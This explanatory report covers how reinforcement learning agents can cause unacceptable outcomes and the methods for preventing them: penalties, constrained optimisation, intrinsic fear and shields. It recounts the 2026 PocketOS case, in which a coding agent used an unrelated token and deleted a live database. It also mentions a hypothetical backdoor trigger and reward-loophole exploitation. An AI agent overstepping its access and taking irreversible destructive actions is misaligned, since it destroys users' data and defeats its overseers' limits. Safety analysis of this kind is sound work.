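# Unacceptable outcomes in reinforcement learning and how to prevent them

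## What counts as an unacceptable outcome

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number that scores the result, and changes its behaviour to score higher next time. It needs to make errors to learn, and most of them do little harm. A few are so bad that the people responsible would never approve them, even once and even during training. These are unacceptable outcomes, which many papers call "catastrophes". Preventing them is a long-standing problem in AI safety, the field that studies how such systems do harm and how to stop it.

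A robot arm that learns to reach for objects by trying out motor commands starts with no information about its own limits, so it may eventually drive a joint into its stop hard enough to snap a gear. A clumsy grasp wastes only a few seconds, but a snapped gear ends the training because a broken arm cannot practise. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) gives the hypothetical but plausible example of a robot that breaks its own hardware to illustrate what an agent has to avoid altogether.

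On 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given*, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental firms use for bookings and customer records. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6. According to the company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, it was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a login credential mismatch. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file, and used it to send a single command to Railway, the cloud company that hosted the data. The command took nine seconds to delete the storage volume holding the live database, along with the backups stored on it. Nobody had asked for a deletion, and Railway's programming interface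 had no confirmation step.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent generated an admission that it had broken a written rule against "destructive/irreversible git commands" that the user had not requested. Git is a tool for tracking versions of code, and deleting a Railway volume is not a git command. The deletion clearly violated the rule's purpose, but not its literal wording.

Reports differ on how much data PocketOS recovered. Crane's first post mentioned a three-month-old backup. The Indian Express's *No warning, no confirmation* described a partial restoration with large gaps, and Techzine wrote that the company could not fully recover the last few months of data. These accounts probably reflect the first days. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) quotes a 27 April message from Crane saying that Railway had recovered the data. Abdelwahab's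 *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written for Railway, says the customer has all of it.

Most of the detail comes from Crane, who had reason to blame his suppliers. Railway confirms the command and the stray token but disputes his claim that its tokens could not be limited to narrower access. Abdelwahab writes that narrower tokens existed, but he concedes that the steps for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious and that the easiest path gave more access than the work required. The case is a useful example of the kind of action at issue, but it does not show that reinforcement learning caused the act. Developers train coding agents partly by reinforcement learning and partly on large bodies of text, and neither man's account helps determine which part, if either, was at fault.

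### How the agent learns

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, use the standard mathematical description, a Markov decision process. It has five parts, $(\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{T}, \mathcal{R}, \gamma)$. $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states the world can be in; for the robot arm, a state is the position and speed of every joint. $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions, here the motor commands. The transition function $\mathcal{T}(s,a,s')$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and the reward function $\mathcal{R}(s,a)$ gives the number the agent receives. The agent's policy, usually written $\pi(a \mid s)$, is the rule by which it chooses: for each state, a probability for each action. (Many agents see only part of the state, say through a camera. Their policy then works from the history of what they have seen and done.)

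Training adjusts the policy to maximise the return, which is the sum of rewards with later ones discounted:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps ahead counts for about 37% of its full value, and one 500 steps ahead for less than 1%. Harm that occurs late therefore has little effect on the sum. The formula also has no category for forbidden results. A snapped gear contributes a low reward, which high rewards at other steps can offset.

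To learn which actions bring reward, the agent has to explore by trying actions whose results it does not yet know. The simplest scheme, epsilon-greedy, usually takes the action that currently looks best, but takes a random one with some small probability. If that probability is 1%, a million steps of training contain about ten thousand random actions, and nothing in the scheme excludes dangerous ones. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) point out in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that the same is true of R-max, another common scheme, which treats untried actions as promising. They add that methods that follow one exploratory plan over many steps could do even more harm, since a bad plan carried out consistently may be more insidious than random actions.

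How much an agent must suffer in order to learn depends on whether it is model-free or model-based. A model-free agent learns from results alone. In Q-learning, a common method of this type, it keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return it can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and corrects the estimate after each step:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

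Here $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. The reward $r$ and the next state $s'$ come from a step the agent really took, so the agent's estimate for the gear-snapping command keeps its initial value until the agent issues that command, or one similar enough for a neural network to generalise from. Saunders and colleagues therefore conclude that, without prior knowledge, a model-free agent will not avoid a catastrophic action until it has tried that action or something like it.

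A model-based agent learns to predict the effects of its actions and uses those predictions to plan. It could in principle foresee a crash it has never had, provided its predictions hold in situations it has never encountered. Prior knowledge can also help an agent foresee such dangers. Amodei and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to learn about tigers and could buy either a tiger or a book about tigers. That person needs to know very little about tigers to see that the book is safer.

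### Unacceptable and merely poor

This report takes the term "unacceptable outcomes" from Leike and colleagues' work on reward modeling, in which people judge an agent's behaviour, a second program learns to predict their judgements, and its predictions serve as the agent's reward. Unacceptable outcomes are the fourth of five challenges they named for the method, which also include the amount of feedback it needs and the agent exploiting loopholes in the learned reward. They describe these outcomes as "so costly that the agent needs to avoid them altogether". Besides the broken robot, they mention emails that a personal assistant should never write and a cooking robot that uses poisonous ingredients. The potential for such outcomes varies considerably by task. An agent that picks music can do less damage than one that cleans a room, and a single robot arm is more confined than an agent with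 a web browser.

Saunders and colleagues define a catastrophic action as one that the overseer, the person who watches and judges the agent, deems "unacceptable under any circumstances (even at the start of training)". A learning car's trainers will tolerate it driving too slowly while it improves, for example, but it must never hit a pedestrian. They deliberately give no formal definition beyond the overseer's verdict. This means nobody has to list every forbidden act in advance (PocketOS's rule about git commands shows how such a list can fail), but it also makes the standard depend on how well the overseer judges.

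Christiano (2016), in *Learning with catastrophes*, defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that we would not let it happen "even a single time". He would mark a record of an agent's behaviour as catastrophic only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision while facing observations we could fairly expect it to handle. A car that hits someone who steps out too close for any brakes to stop it in time has not failed in this sense. The restriction matters because Christiano assumes that some policy never produces a catastrophe, whatever the world does. A reader's comment under the post observes that this cannot be true if the judge looks only at outcomes and the world can do anything, since some possible world produces the bad outcome regardless of what the agent does.

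How bad an action is also depends on the circumstances. At the time of the PocketOS deletion, the same action could be undone for 48 hours if taken through Railway's web dashboard, so the agent's mistake would have been a nuisance there. Railway has since added the same delay to its API, which makes the same command much less harmful than it was in April.

*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* also quotes two conditions that Christiano proposed for a notion of "acceptable" behaviour. The first is that we can be content with a model if it always behaves acceptably and earns a high reward on average. The second is that requiring acceptable behaviour at all times "wouldn't make a hard problem too much harder". Designers therefore have to forbid enough to meet the first condition without forbidding so much that they violate the second. This should leave a fairly small set of forbidden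 acts that a competent agent can always avoid. Honest mistakes and failing to do anything useful are both acceptable on this view.

That last allowance is hard to apply to the PocketOS deletion. If the agent's own account is accurate, it guessed that the volume belonged only to staging, so the deletion was something like an honest mistake, but one that no overseer would have approved. Running an irreversible command on a guess seems to be a bad decision in itself, whatever the guess was about. But then "honest mistake" has to exclude recklessness, and someone has to decide how much checking is enough.

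Whichever reading one prefers, the standard concerns the worst case. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) distinguish low-stakes settings, where no single action is catastrophic and good average performance will do, from high-stakes ones, where rare failures matter. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* includes a small model of how far a good record carries. Suppose an agent behaves acceptably through all $N$ steps of training, then runs for $M$ more steps of exactly the same kind, and suppose we began by treating every failure rate as equally likely. The chance of at least one unacceptable action in those $M$ steps works out at

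$$\frac{M}{N+M+1}$$

If the agent is used for as long as it was trained, the probability is about one half. Reducing it to 1% requires training to last roughly 99 times as long as use. Most real systems are used for longer than they are trained, and the assumption that nothing changes after training is optimistic.

Nobody can fully demonstrate that a system will never cause an unacceptable outcome, so later work tends to state the requirement as a probability. *Safety Cases* (2024), which covers how developers might argue that an AI system is safe enough to release, proposes that they first specify the unacceptable outcomes and then argue that each part of the system is sufficiently unlikely to cause one.

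### Why prevention is hard

Leike and colleagues point out that an agent doing a complex task will always encounter unfamiliar parts of its environment, and that it has to learn which states are unsafe without visiting them. Learning without such visits is nearly a contradiction for a model-free agent, as the Q-learning rule shows. The information has to come from a person, a model of the world, or a milder mishap that resembles the serious one.

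The agent also has to stay safe when its inputs change or when someone tampers with them. Amodei and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that uses harsh chemicals in an office because it learned to use them on factory floors, or that washes an office pet with soap the first time it meets one. Such a system may be confident but wrong, and a safety check that itself relies on machine learning can also fail without any sign. Testing may not help much against inputs that an adversary has designed for the system to misread. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* also gives Christiano's example of a model that misbehaves only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a very large number whose factors nobody has published. No tester can write that input today, but somebody might publish the factors while the model is in use.

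Much research on reinforcement learning takes place in simulators, where neither difficulty is visible. A simulated agent can visit unsafe states without consequence because the researcher can restart the program. Saunders and colleagues note that researchers do not mind if an agent dies millions of times while learning an Atari game. For their own experiments, in which a person blocked bad actions, Saunders and colleagues had to designate certain game events as catastrophic. Simulators also tend to present the same kinds of situations in testing as in training, and they contain no adversary unless somebody builds one.

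An agent can learn about dangers in simulation and apply what it learns in the real world, as is common practice for robots. This works to the extent that the simulator is accurate. Saunders and colleagues consider accurate simulation of people infeasible for many tasks, and safety matters most in tasks that involve people. The test environment must also stay separate from the real one. Programmers use a staging environment so that errors there do no harm, but at PocketOS one stray token let an error in staging reach the live data.

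### Side effects and unsafe exploration

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* distinguishes two ways an agent can reach an unacceptable outcome. In the first, the objective leaves something out. For example, a robot rewarded for moving a box across a room knocks over a vase in its path because the reward function does not include vases. This is called a side effect. More training will not fix it, because even an agent with perfect knowledge and unlimited data would break the vase if that saved time. The designer can add a penalty for breaking vases, but the robot could also damage walls or electrical sockets, and nobody can list everything that needs a penalty.

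In unsafe exploration, the objective may be correct, but the agent causes harm because it does not yet know the consequences of its actions. For example, a cleaning robot trying out ways to mop might put a wet mop into an electrical outlet. After enough training it will not do so again, but the first attempt may already have started a fire.

The distinction matters because fixing one problem may not fix the other. A robot with a perfect reward function can still make the mistake with the mop, and a perfectly careful learner will still break a vase that nobody told it to value. The two problems are also hard to tell apart from outside. The PocketOS deletion looks more like ignorance, if the agent's text is reliable, but the agent's training may equally have given no weight to other people's data.

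When only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them, they can program the agent to avoid them. Amodei and colleagues mention a robot helicopter with a fixed routine that overrides the learned policy and gains height whenever the ground is too near. For agents whose possible failures nobody can list, researchers have pursued four main approaches. The most direct is to attach a large penalty to the outcome and let the agent learn to avoid it. The second is to measure harm separately from reward and set a limit on it that no amount of reward can offset. The third is to have a person, or a classifier trained on that person's decisions, block bad actions before they take effect. The fourth is to make the agent cautious in general, so that it avoids drastic changes and asks for help when unsure, even when nobody has anticipated the danger.

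## Putting a large penalty in the reward

The simplest way to handle an unacceptable outcome is to subtract a large number from the reward whenever the outcome occurs, and leave the rest of the training unchanged. Every reinforcement learning algorithm already maximises a sum of rewards, so a penalty works with all of them and doesn't require a second system or someone to watch the agent.

A penalty also makes sense because almost every useful action carries some risk. Any car that leaves a garage, for example, might kill someone. Somebody has to decide how much risk to accept for a given benefit, and a penalty makes that decision a number that others can inspect and dispute.

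Take a robot gripper that can move fast or slowly. Moving fast earns 10 per episode (one complete attempt at the task) but breaks the gripper with probability 0.02. Moving slowly earns 6 and never breaks it. If a break costs a penalty $P$, moving fast is worth $10 - 0.02P$ on average, and the two options are equally good when

$$P = \frac{10 - 6}{0.02} = 200$$

With a penalty of 300 and a true risk of 0.02, moving fast is worth only 4, so an agent that knows the risk moves slowly. But if it estimates the risk at 0.005, it values moving fast at $10 - 0.005 \times 300 = 8.5$, and moves fast. An agent would make this estimate after seeing one break in 200 fast episodes, and the chance of seeing one break or none in that many episodes is about 9%. A penalty above 800 would make the agent move slowly despite this error, but might not be enough for a larger one.

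Making the penalty infinite doesn't solve this, because it makes every risky action equally bad. If moving slowly also has a one-in-a-million chance of breaking the gripper, both options are worth minus infinity, and the agent has no reason to prefer the safer one. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) lists the general requirement as an axiom called continuity. Under this axiom, given a good, a middling and a bad outcome, there must be some gamble between the good and the bad that is exactly as attractive as the middling one. Only a finite penalty satisfies it, but with a finite penalty, some amount of reward will always be enough to outweigh a broken gripper.

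In theory a finite penalty can still be enough. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) proves that, if failure always follows within a bounded time once it becomes unavoidable, any penalty above some finite threshold makes every optimal policy safe and the best of the safe policies. The threshold grows exponentially as that time increases relative to how far ahead the agent looks. With a discount factor of 0.99, a break that comes 500 steps after the fatal mistake would need a penalty of more than 45,000 to have the effect that 300 has on an immediate break.

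Designers often choose the size of the penalty by hand. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which covers self-driving cars, describes the basic collision penalty as a manually chosen negative number, with variants that increase with the crash's speed or damage. In *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving* (2019), policies became more risk-averse as the collision penalty rose.

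A designer can easily set the penalty far too low without noticing. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) estimates the break-even point of published reward functions, which is how many kilometres per collision a car must manage before the reward favours driving over staying put. For the gripper with a penalty of 300, the equivalent is 75 fast episodes per break. The figures for American drivers, including a rough one for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old, lie towards the safe end of the paper's chart. Any reward function with a break-even point below the drunk teenager's kilometres per collision would score that teenager's driving as better than leaving the car parked.

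### Whether one number can express the goal

The case for penalties draws on a broader claim, the reward hypothesis, which the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton put forward in 2004. It holds that we can think of any goal as maximising the expected sum of a single number. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), including Sutton, go further and conjecture that maximising such a number in a rich environment could produce intelligence. Their remark that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, as well as risk-averse preferences, is more relevant to prevention.

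Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply in *Scalar reward is not enough* that a weighted sum can reach only some of the possible trade-offs between objectives. It also cannot represent a strict priority, in which safety always comes first and reward only decides between equally safe options.

A budget for breakages shows the first problem. Suppose a laboratory can afford one broken gripper per hundred episodes. The best policy is to move fast in a random half of the episodes, which earns 8 on average and breaks the gripper at exactly the permitted rate. Now try to get that behaviour from a penalty. If the agent moves fast in a fraction $q$ of episodes, its average is

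$$6 + q\,(4 - 0.02P)$$

This is a straight line in $q$, so the best policy is to move fast every time when $P$ is below 200 and never to move fast when $P$ is above 200. At exactly 200 every mixture scores the same, so no penalty makes moving fast half the time the single best choice.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove a general version. They show that no reward that depends only on the current state and action (a Markovian reward) ranks policies in the same way as the goal of maximising one quantity while keeping another above a threshold, except in degenerate cases such as a threshold that every policy meets. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, apply the point to animals that must gather food within a survival budget. They trace the failure partly to another axiom behind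 the reward hypothesis, independence, which requires that mixing the same third option into two alternatives never reverses the preference between them. The gripper budget violates this axiom. Moving slowly beats moving fast, because moving fast all the time breaks the budget, but mixing slow movement equally into both options reverses the preference, because an even mix of fast and slow beats slow alone.

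Skalse and Abate illustrate risk aversion with someone who prefers a guaranteed reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing. Economists usually model this by applying a function that flattens out, such as a logarithm, to the total reward, so that each extra unit counts for less. Skalse and Abate prove that this cannot work with Markovian rewards when the discount factor is at least 0.5, because if two such rewards rank every possible course of events in the same way, one total is a rescaled and shifted copy of the other.

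The remark about risk-averse preferences is consistent with this result, because Silver and colleagues never required the reward to be Markovian. They let everything the environment sends the agent, including the reward, depend on the whole history. Bowling and colleagues show that such a reward always exists if preferences satisfy the four standard axioms of expected utility. The reward at each step can be the change in the utility of everything that has happened so far. A single number can therefore express risk-averse goals, provided that whoever computes it can remember the entire past. It still cannot express the breakage budget, because the expected value of any reward is a straight line in $q$.

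This may matter less than it first appears for outcomes that nobody would accept even once. A budget of zero allows only the slow gripper, and any penalty above 200 leads to the same choice. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal under some Markovian reward. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) constructs such a reward by giving +1 whenever the agent does what the desired policy would do and −1 otherwise. But a designer who could write that reward would already know the right action in every state.

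Skalse and Abate's better argument is that agents in complex environments rarely find the optimal policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect ones correctly. A gripper that stands still earns 0 and breaks nothing. With a penalty of 300, moving fast scores 4, so the reward ranks an agent that regularly breaks its gripper above one that has not yet learned to do anything. A penalty above 500 reverses that ranking. But a policy that earns 10 and breaks the gripper once in a thousand episodes would need a penalty above 10,000, and a rarer failure would need more. If the risk can be arbitrarily small, no finite penalty ranks every safe policy above every risky one. This is a serious weakness during training, when the agent's policy is still imperfect.

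Some requirements concern what the agent could still do rather than what happens. Skalse and Abate give the example "you should always be able to return to the start state". In any one known environment, a designer could list the states from which the agent can't return and penalise them, but Skalse and Abate prove that no ordinary reward captures the instruction in every environment. An overseer may also refuse to say how much extra speed would justify a pedestrian's death. As *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out, a reward function can encode only goals whose values someone is willing to compare on a common scale.

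Weighted sums are still used. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) defends them as easy to compute and interpret, and sets the weights by asking people to choose between behaviours. Someone who prefers the slow gripper when the risk is 0.02, but the fast one when it is 0.01, implies a penalty between 200 and 400. This seems better than guessing the penalty, but it may not work for a group. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) shows that pooled preferences can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of scores can reproduce that.

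### Learning from the penalty

Even when the penalty is well chosen, a model-free agent has to break the gripper to learn about it, and one break is usually not enough. With a penalty of 300 and a risk of 0.02, the penalty makes the result of a fast episode vary with a standard deviation of 42, while the true average difference between fast and slow is only 2. To estimate the average for moving fast with a standard error of 1, the agent would need about 1,760 fast episodes and would break about 35 grippers.

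Large penalties work much less well when disasters must be very rare. *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2016) shows that, to keep the probability of an accident below $p$, the penalty must be far larger than $1/p$. A target of one in a billion therefore needs a penalty well above a billion. The training method estimates from samples how each change to the policy would affect the average reward, and a few enormous penalties dominate those estimates. The paper's solution is to leave safety out of the learned part and enforce it with hard constraints.

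Designers can reduce the problem, but the methods have drawbacks. Many training programs clip rewards to a fixed range, often −1 to 1, to keep the updates stable, but a penalty of 300 then counts no more than a penalty of 1. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* suggests starting with a small collision penalty and raising it to its true value as the policy improves. This makes learning easier, but the penalty is smallest early in training, when the agent drives worst, so the method is tolerable only in a simulator.

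Leike and colleagues also object that later rewards can make up for a large penalty, for instance when the agent has found a loophole in the reward. Suppose a faulty sensor gives a reward of 1,000 for an object the gripper never picked up, and exploiting the fault means breaking the gripper. A penalty of 300 will not stop the agent. Errors in the agent's model of the world could make this worse, since an agent that wrongly predicts a large reward will accept the penalty to get it. Leike and colleagues suggest that blocking such actions can be more effective than discouraging them.

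### Forgetting the danger

An agent that has learned to avoid a disaster may also forget that the states leading to it are dangerous. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, studied this in deep Q-networks, which use a neural network to estimate the values in Q-learning. An agent that keeps a separate table entry for every state retains what it has learned about a dangerous one, but a neural network shares its parameters across all states, so each training update can change its estimates for states the agent has not visited recently.

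Success therefore undermines itself. As the agent gets better at avoiding a disaster, examples of it become a tiny share of the training data, or drop out altogether if the agent keeps only its recent experience. Nothing then stops the network's estimates from drifting until the dangerous action looks attractive again. Lipton and colleagues argue that a large negative reward does not help, because the agent forgets the penalty along with the event. (The penalty-only agents that Saunders and colleagues trained on Atari games never stopped causing catastrophes either.)

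The demonstration task, Adventure Seeker, is very simple. A player stands on a hill, at a position between 0 and 1, and steps left or right. The reward at each step equals the position, but stepping past either end causes a fatal fall. A good policy is to go left above some position and right below it. The deep Q-network learned a good policy quickly, but with further training it collapsed into always going right.

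The remedy, which they call intrinsic fear, adds a second network that predicts the probability $F(s)$ that state $s$ will lead to catastrophe within a set number of steps, the fear radius. Whenever a catastrophe occurs, the program stores the states just before it in a danger buffer, and it stores states further from any catastrophe in a safe buffer. It trains the fear network on equal numbers from each and never discards the dangerous ones. The agent then learns from a reduced target:

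$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - \lambda F(s')$$

The fear factor $\lambda$ sets the size of the deduction, and the program raises it gradually from zero. A plain collision penalty gives a near miss the same score as passing at a safe distance, but the fear term lowers the value of states that come before the disaster, when the agent can still avoid it.

On Adventure Seeker, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs. On Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, some agents with a fear radius of 5 steps kept failing because the warning came too late to save the pole, so Lipton and colleagues widened the radius to 20. They also tried only replaying past catastrophes more often, but this did no better than the ordinary network, so the early warning seems to matter as well as the memory of past catastrophes.

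"Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear" proves a limit on how much reward the agent loses by training with the fear penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the designer is right that the best policy enters the danger zone with probability at most $\epsilon$, the agent loses at most $\lambda\epsilon$ in average reward, where $\lambda$ scales the penalty. The proof does not limit the number of catastrophes. The fear network also has to be trained on catastrophes, so the method can reduce repeat disasters but cannot prevent the first.

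In the Atari experiments, Lipton and colleagues counted each lost life as a catastrophe. Agents with intrinsic fear scored higher than ordinary agents on all three games. They also lost fewer lives on Asteroids, but on Seaquest they lost lives at about the same rate as ordinary agents. The fear term is still a finite penalty, and Lipton and colleagues suspect that the Seaquest agent had found a way of playing in which the extra points outweighed the penalty for losing lives.

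## Setting limits that reward cannot offset

If no amount of reward should make up for a broken gripper, the designer can count breakages separately and cap them. At each step, the agent then receives a reward, which it maximises as before, and a cost, which it has to keep under a limit that stays the same however much reward it earns.

A limit is also easier to choose than a penalty, because the designer states it in units of harm, such as breakages per episode, and never has to decide how much reward each unit of harm should cancel. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, show how sensitive the results can be to the size of the penalty. They rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a wide circle and penalized it for leaving a zone narrower than the circle. With a penalty of 1 the robot committed an enormous number of violations, and with a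 penalty of 5 it never learned to earn any reward. A useful value presumably lies between the two, but the designer would have to retrain the robot repeatedly to find it.

The standard formulation is the constrained Markov decision process, which Achiam and colleagues take from Eitan Altman's 1999 book of that name. It adds a cost function $C(s,a)$ and a limit $d$ to the ordinary decision process. Write $J_R(\pi)$ for the expected return of a policy and $J_C(\pi)$ for its expected total cost:

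$$J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, C(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

The agent's task is then

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

A designer can add further costs, each with its own limit.

For the gripper, suppose each breakage has a cost of 1 and set $d = 0.01$, the laboratory's limit of one breakage per 100 episodes. An agent that moves fast in a fraction $q$ of episodes has an expected cost of $0.02q$, so the limit requires $q \le 0.5$. The best policy under this constraint is therefore to move fast in half of the episodes and slowly in the rest, which earns an average reward of 8. No penalty could make this mix the only optimal policy.

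The agent uses its whole allowance, so over 10,000 episodes the laboratory should expect to replace about 100 grippers even though the agent stays within its limit. A limit on the expected number of breakages does not forbid any particular breakage.

The constraint still helps against loopholes. The faulty sensor gives a reward of 1,000 whenever the agent breaks the gripper in a certain way, so under a penalty of 300 the agent would break a gripper in every episode. Under the constraint, it can do so in only 1% of episodes. It exploits the fault as often as that limit allows and moves slowly in the other episodes, for an average reward of about 16 per episode.

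Discounting makes the budget looser than it looks. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a breakage at step 500 adds only 0.0066 to the total cost, so a policy that breaks the gripper at step 500 of every episode would satisfy a limit of 0.01. The designer can avoid this by leaving costs undiscounted, but most algorithms assume the discounted formula.

### Finding a policy within the limit

When the states are few and the designer knows every transition probability, linear programming finds the best policy exactly. Otherwise the agent has to learn it, and a common method uses a Lagrange multiplier, $\lambda$, which acts as an adjustable price on cost:

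$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big)$$

The training program runs the current policy for a while and estimates its average cost. It changes the policy to increase $\mathcal{L}$ at the current price, and then changes the price:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \alpha\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\big)$$

The multiplier therefore rises while cost exceeds the limit and falls when it does not, at a speed that $\alpha$ sets.

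Suppose the gripper's multiplier starts at zero and $\alpha$ is 1,000. Breakages carry no penalty at first, so the agent always moves fast. Its cost of 0.02 is 0.01 above the limit, so the multiplier rises by 10 at each update and reaches 200, the break-even penalty, after 20 updates. Once the multiplier passes 200, the agent switches to moving slowly, the cost drops to zero, and the multiplier falls until the agent speeds up again. From then on the policy alternates between fast and slow, and its average breakage rate matches the limit. But if each update takes 100 episodes, the agent breaks about 40 grippers before it first slows down, twice what the limit allows over those 2,000 episodes.

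At any moment during training, then, the multiplier is an ordinary penalty that a large enough reward can outweigh. The method guarantees compliance with the limit only after training converges. Achiam and colleagues saw this with a four-legged robot, which stayed roughly within its limit until it learned to run, around the 350th update. It then went well over the limit before the multiplier could catch up. In simpler tasks, they tried starting the multiplier at 1,000, which kept the agent within the limit but could greatly reduce its reward.

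Their own algorithm, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), aims to keep every policy along the way within the limit. At each update it uses data from the current policy $\pi_k$ to predict how a small change would affect return and cost, and then picks the best change that it predicts to be safe:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\big[A_R(s,a)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[A_C(s,a)\big] \le d, \quad \bar{D}_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k) \le \delta$$

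Here $A_R$ and $A_C$ measure how much more reward or cost an action brings than the old policy's average in the same state. The last condition keeps the new policy close to the old one, because the predictions are based on states the old policy visited. $\bar{D}_{KL}$ measures how far apart the two policies' action probabilities are, and $\delta$ is the largest permitted distance.

In theory the guarantee can be complete. Achiam and colleagues derive an update that never lowers the return and never breaks the limit, provided the first policy is within it. This update subtracts a charge for every departure from the old policy, and when $\gamma$ is close to 1 the charge is so steep that training would crawl. CPO replaces the charge with the fixed distance $\delta$, which permits larger steps but weakens the guarantee to

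$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\epsilon_C$ is the largest change in expected cost that the new policy's choice of action brings about in any one state. With $\delta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the extra term is about $1{,}400\,\epsilon_C$. To be sure that the gripper's cost stayed below 0.02, twice the limit, $\epsilon_C$ would have to be below 0.00001. The bound is correct but far too loose to protect a gripper.

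CPO needs further approximations to work with neural networks. The program treats the effect of each change as linear, estimates it from samples, and shrinks the step if the result seems to break the limit. If the policy is over the limit and no permitted step would bring it back, the program ignores reward and only reduces cost. Achiam and colleagues also add a safety margin by adding the predicted probability of entering an unsafe state soon to the cost. In their simulated tasks, CPO kept costs close to the limit, while the Lagrangian method often overshot or overcorrected. In the two simplest tasks, the CPO agents also settled at almost exactly the maximum cost allowed.

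### Averages, probabilities and zero

A designer may care more about how often something happens than about an average quantity. *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2023) describes walking robots trained with limits of both kinds. For an event such as the robot's body hitting the ground, the cost is 1 when it happens and 0 otherwise, so the average cost equals the event's probability. The researchers also limit the average speed at which a foot slides, since this can hardly be zero on a slippery surface. The mathematics is the same for both, and a limit on probability still allows the event to happen up to the set probability.

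Some robot studies enforce such a limit by cutting off the agent's future rewards. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) trains a two-legged robot called Bolt by treating violations as reasons to end the episode. *Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors* (2025) describes the same technique as a random termination of future rewards. The advantage over a fixed penalty is that the loss grows with the reward the agent could still have earned. However, the agent keeps any reward it has already collected.

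Setting $d = 0$ for outcomes that nobody would accept even once can leave the problem with no solution. If even moving slowly carries a one-in-a-million risk, no policy satisfies the limit.

Learning to meet a limit of zero is also difficult. Agents usually choose their actions partly at random during training, so they may still choose a bad one. Kim and colleagues say that zero is hard to satisfy under these conditions, and they set five of their six probability limits to 0.025 instead. Their algorithm could not use zero in any case. It adds a term proportional to $\log(d - J_C)$ to the objective, which falls towards minus infinity as the cost approaches the limit. If $d$ is zero and costs cannot be negative, the logarithm is undefined for every policy.

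A training program also cannot confirm from samples that a cost is zero. A policy that breaks the gripper once in a thousand episodes has a 90% chance of completing a batch of 100 without breaking it. In that case, the program would record a cost of zero and leave the policy unchanged.

### Checking every step

The alternative to a cost budget is to impose the limit at every step. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Magliano, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches. Methods that learn to meet a budget need little prior knowledge, but they cannot ensure safety at each step and offer only a probabilistic guarantee after training has converged. Methods that protect each step usually need an accurate model of how the system moves, or safety functions hand-written by an expert.

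A shield is a component that makes this check on each action. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) build one from a rule about what must never happen and a simplified model of what the environment can do. Their example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Up to 1 litre flows out each second. A valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres a second when open, and to limit wear it must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each switch.

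Before training starts, a program computes the safe set, meaning the states from which the controller can always avoid breaking the rule. The program begins with every state that obeys the rule. It then removes any state in which every available action might lead outside the set, and repeats this until no more states need removing. When the agent runs, the shield allows an action only if every outcome possible under the model lies inside the safe set.

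In the tank, opening the valve could add 6 litres before the controller can close it again, so the shield blocks opening when the level is above 93 litres. Likewise, closing the valve could lower the level by 3 litres, so the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres. Between these levels the agent can learn which filling pattern uses the least energy, and nobody has to model the heater.

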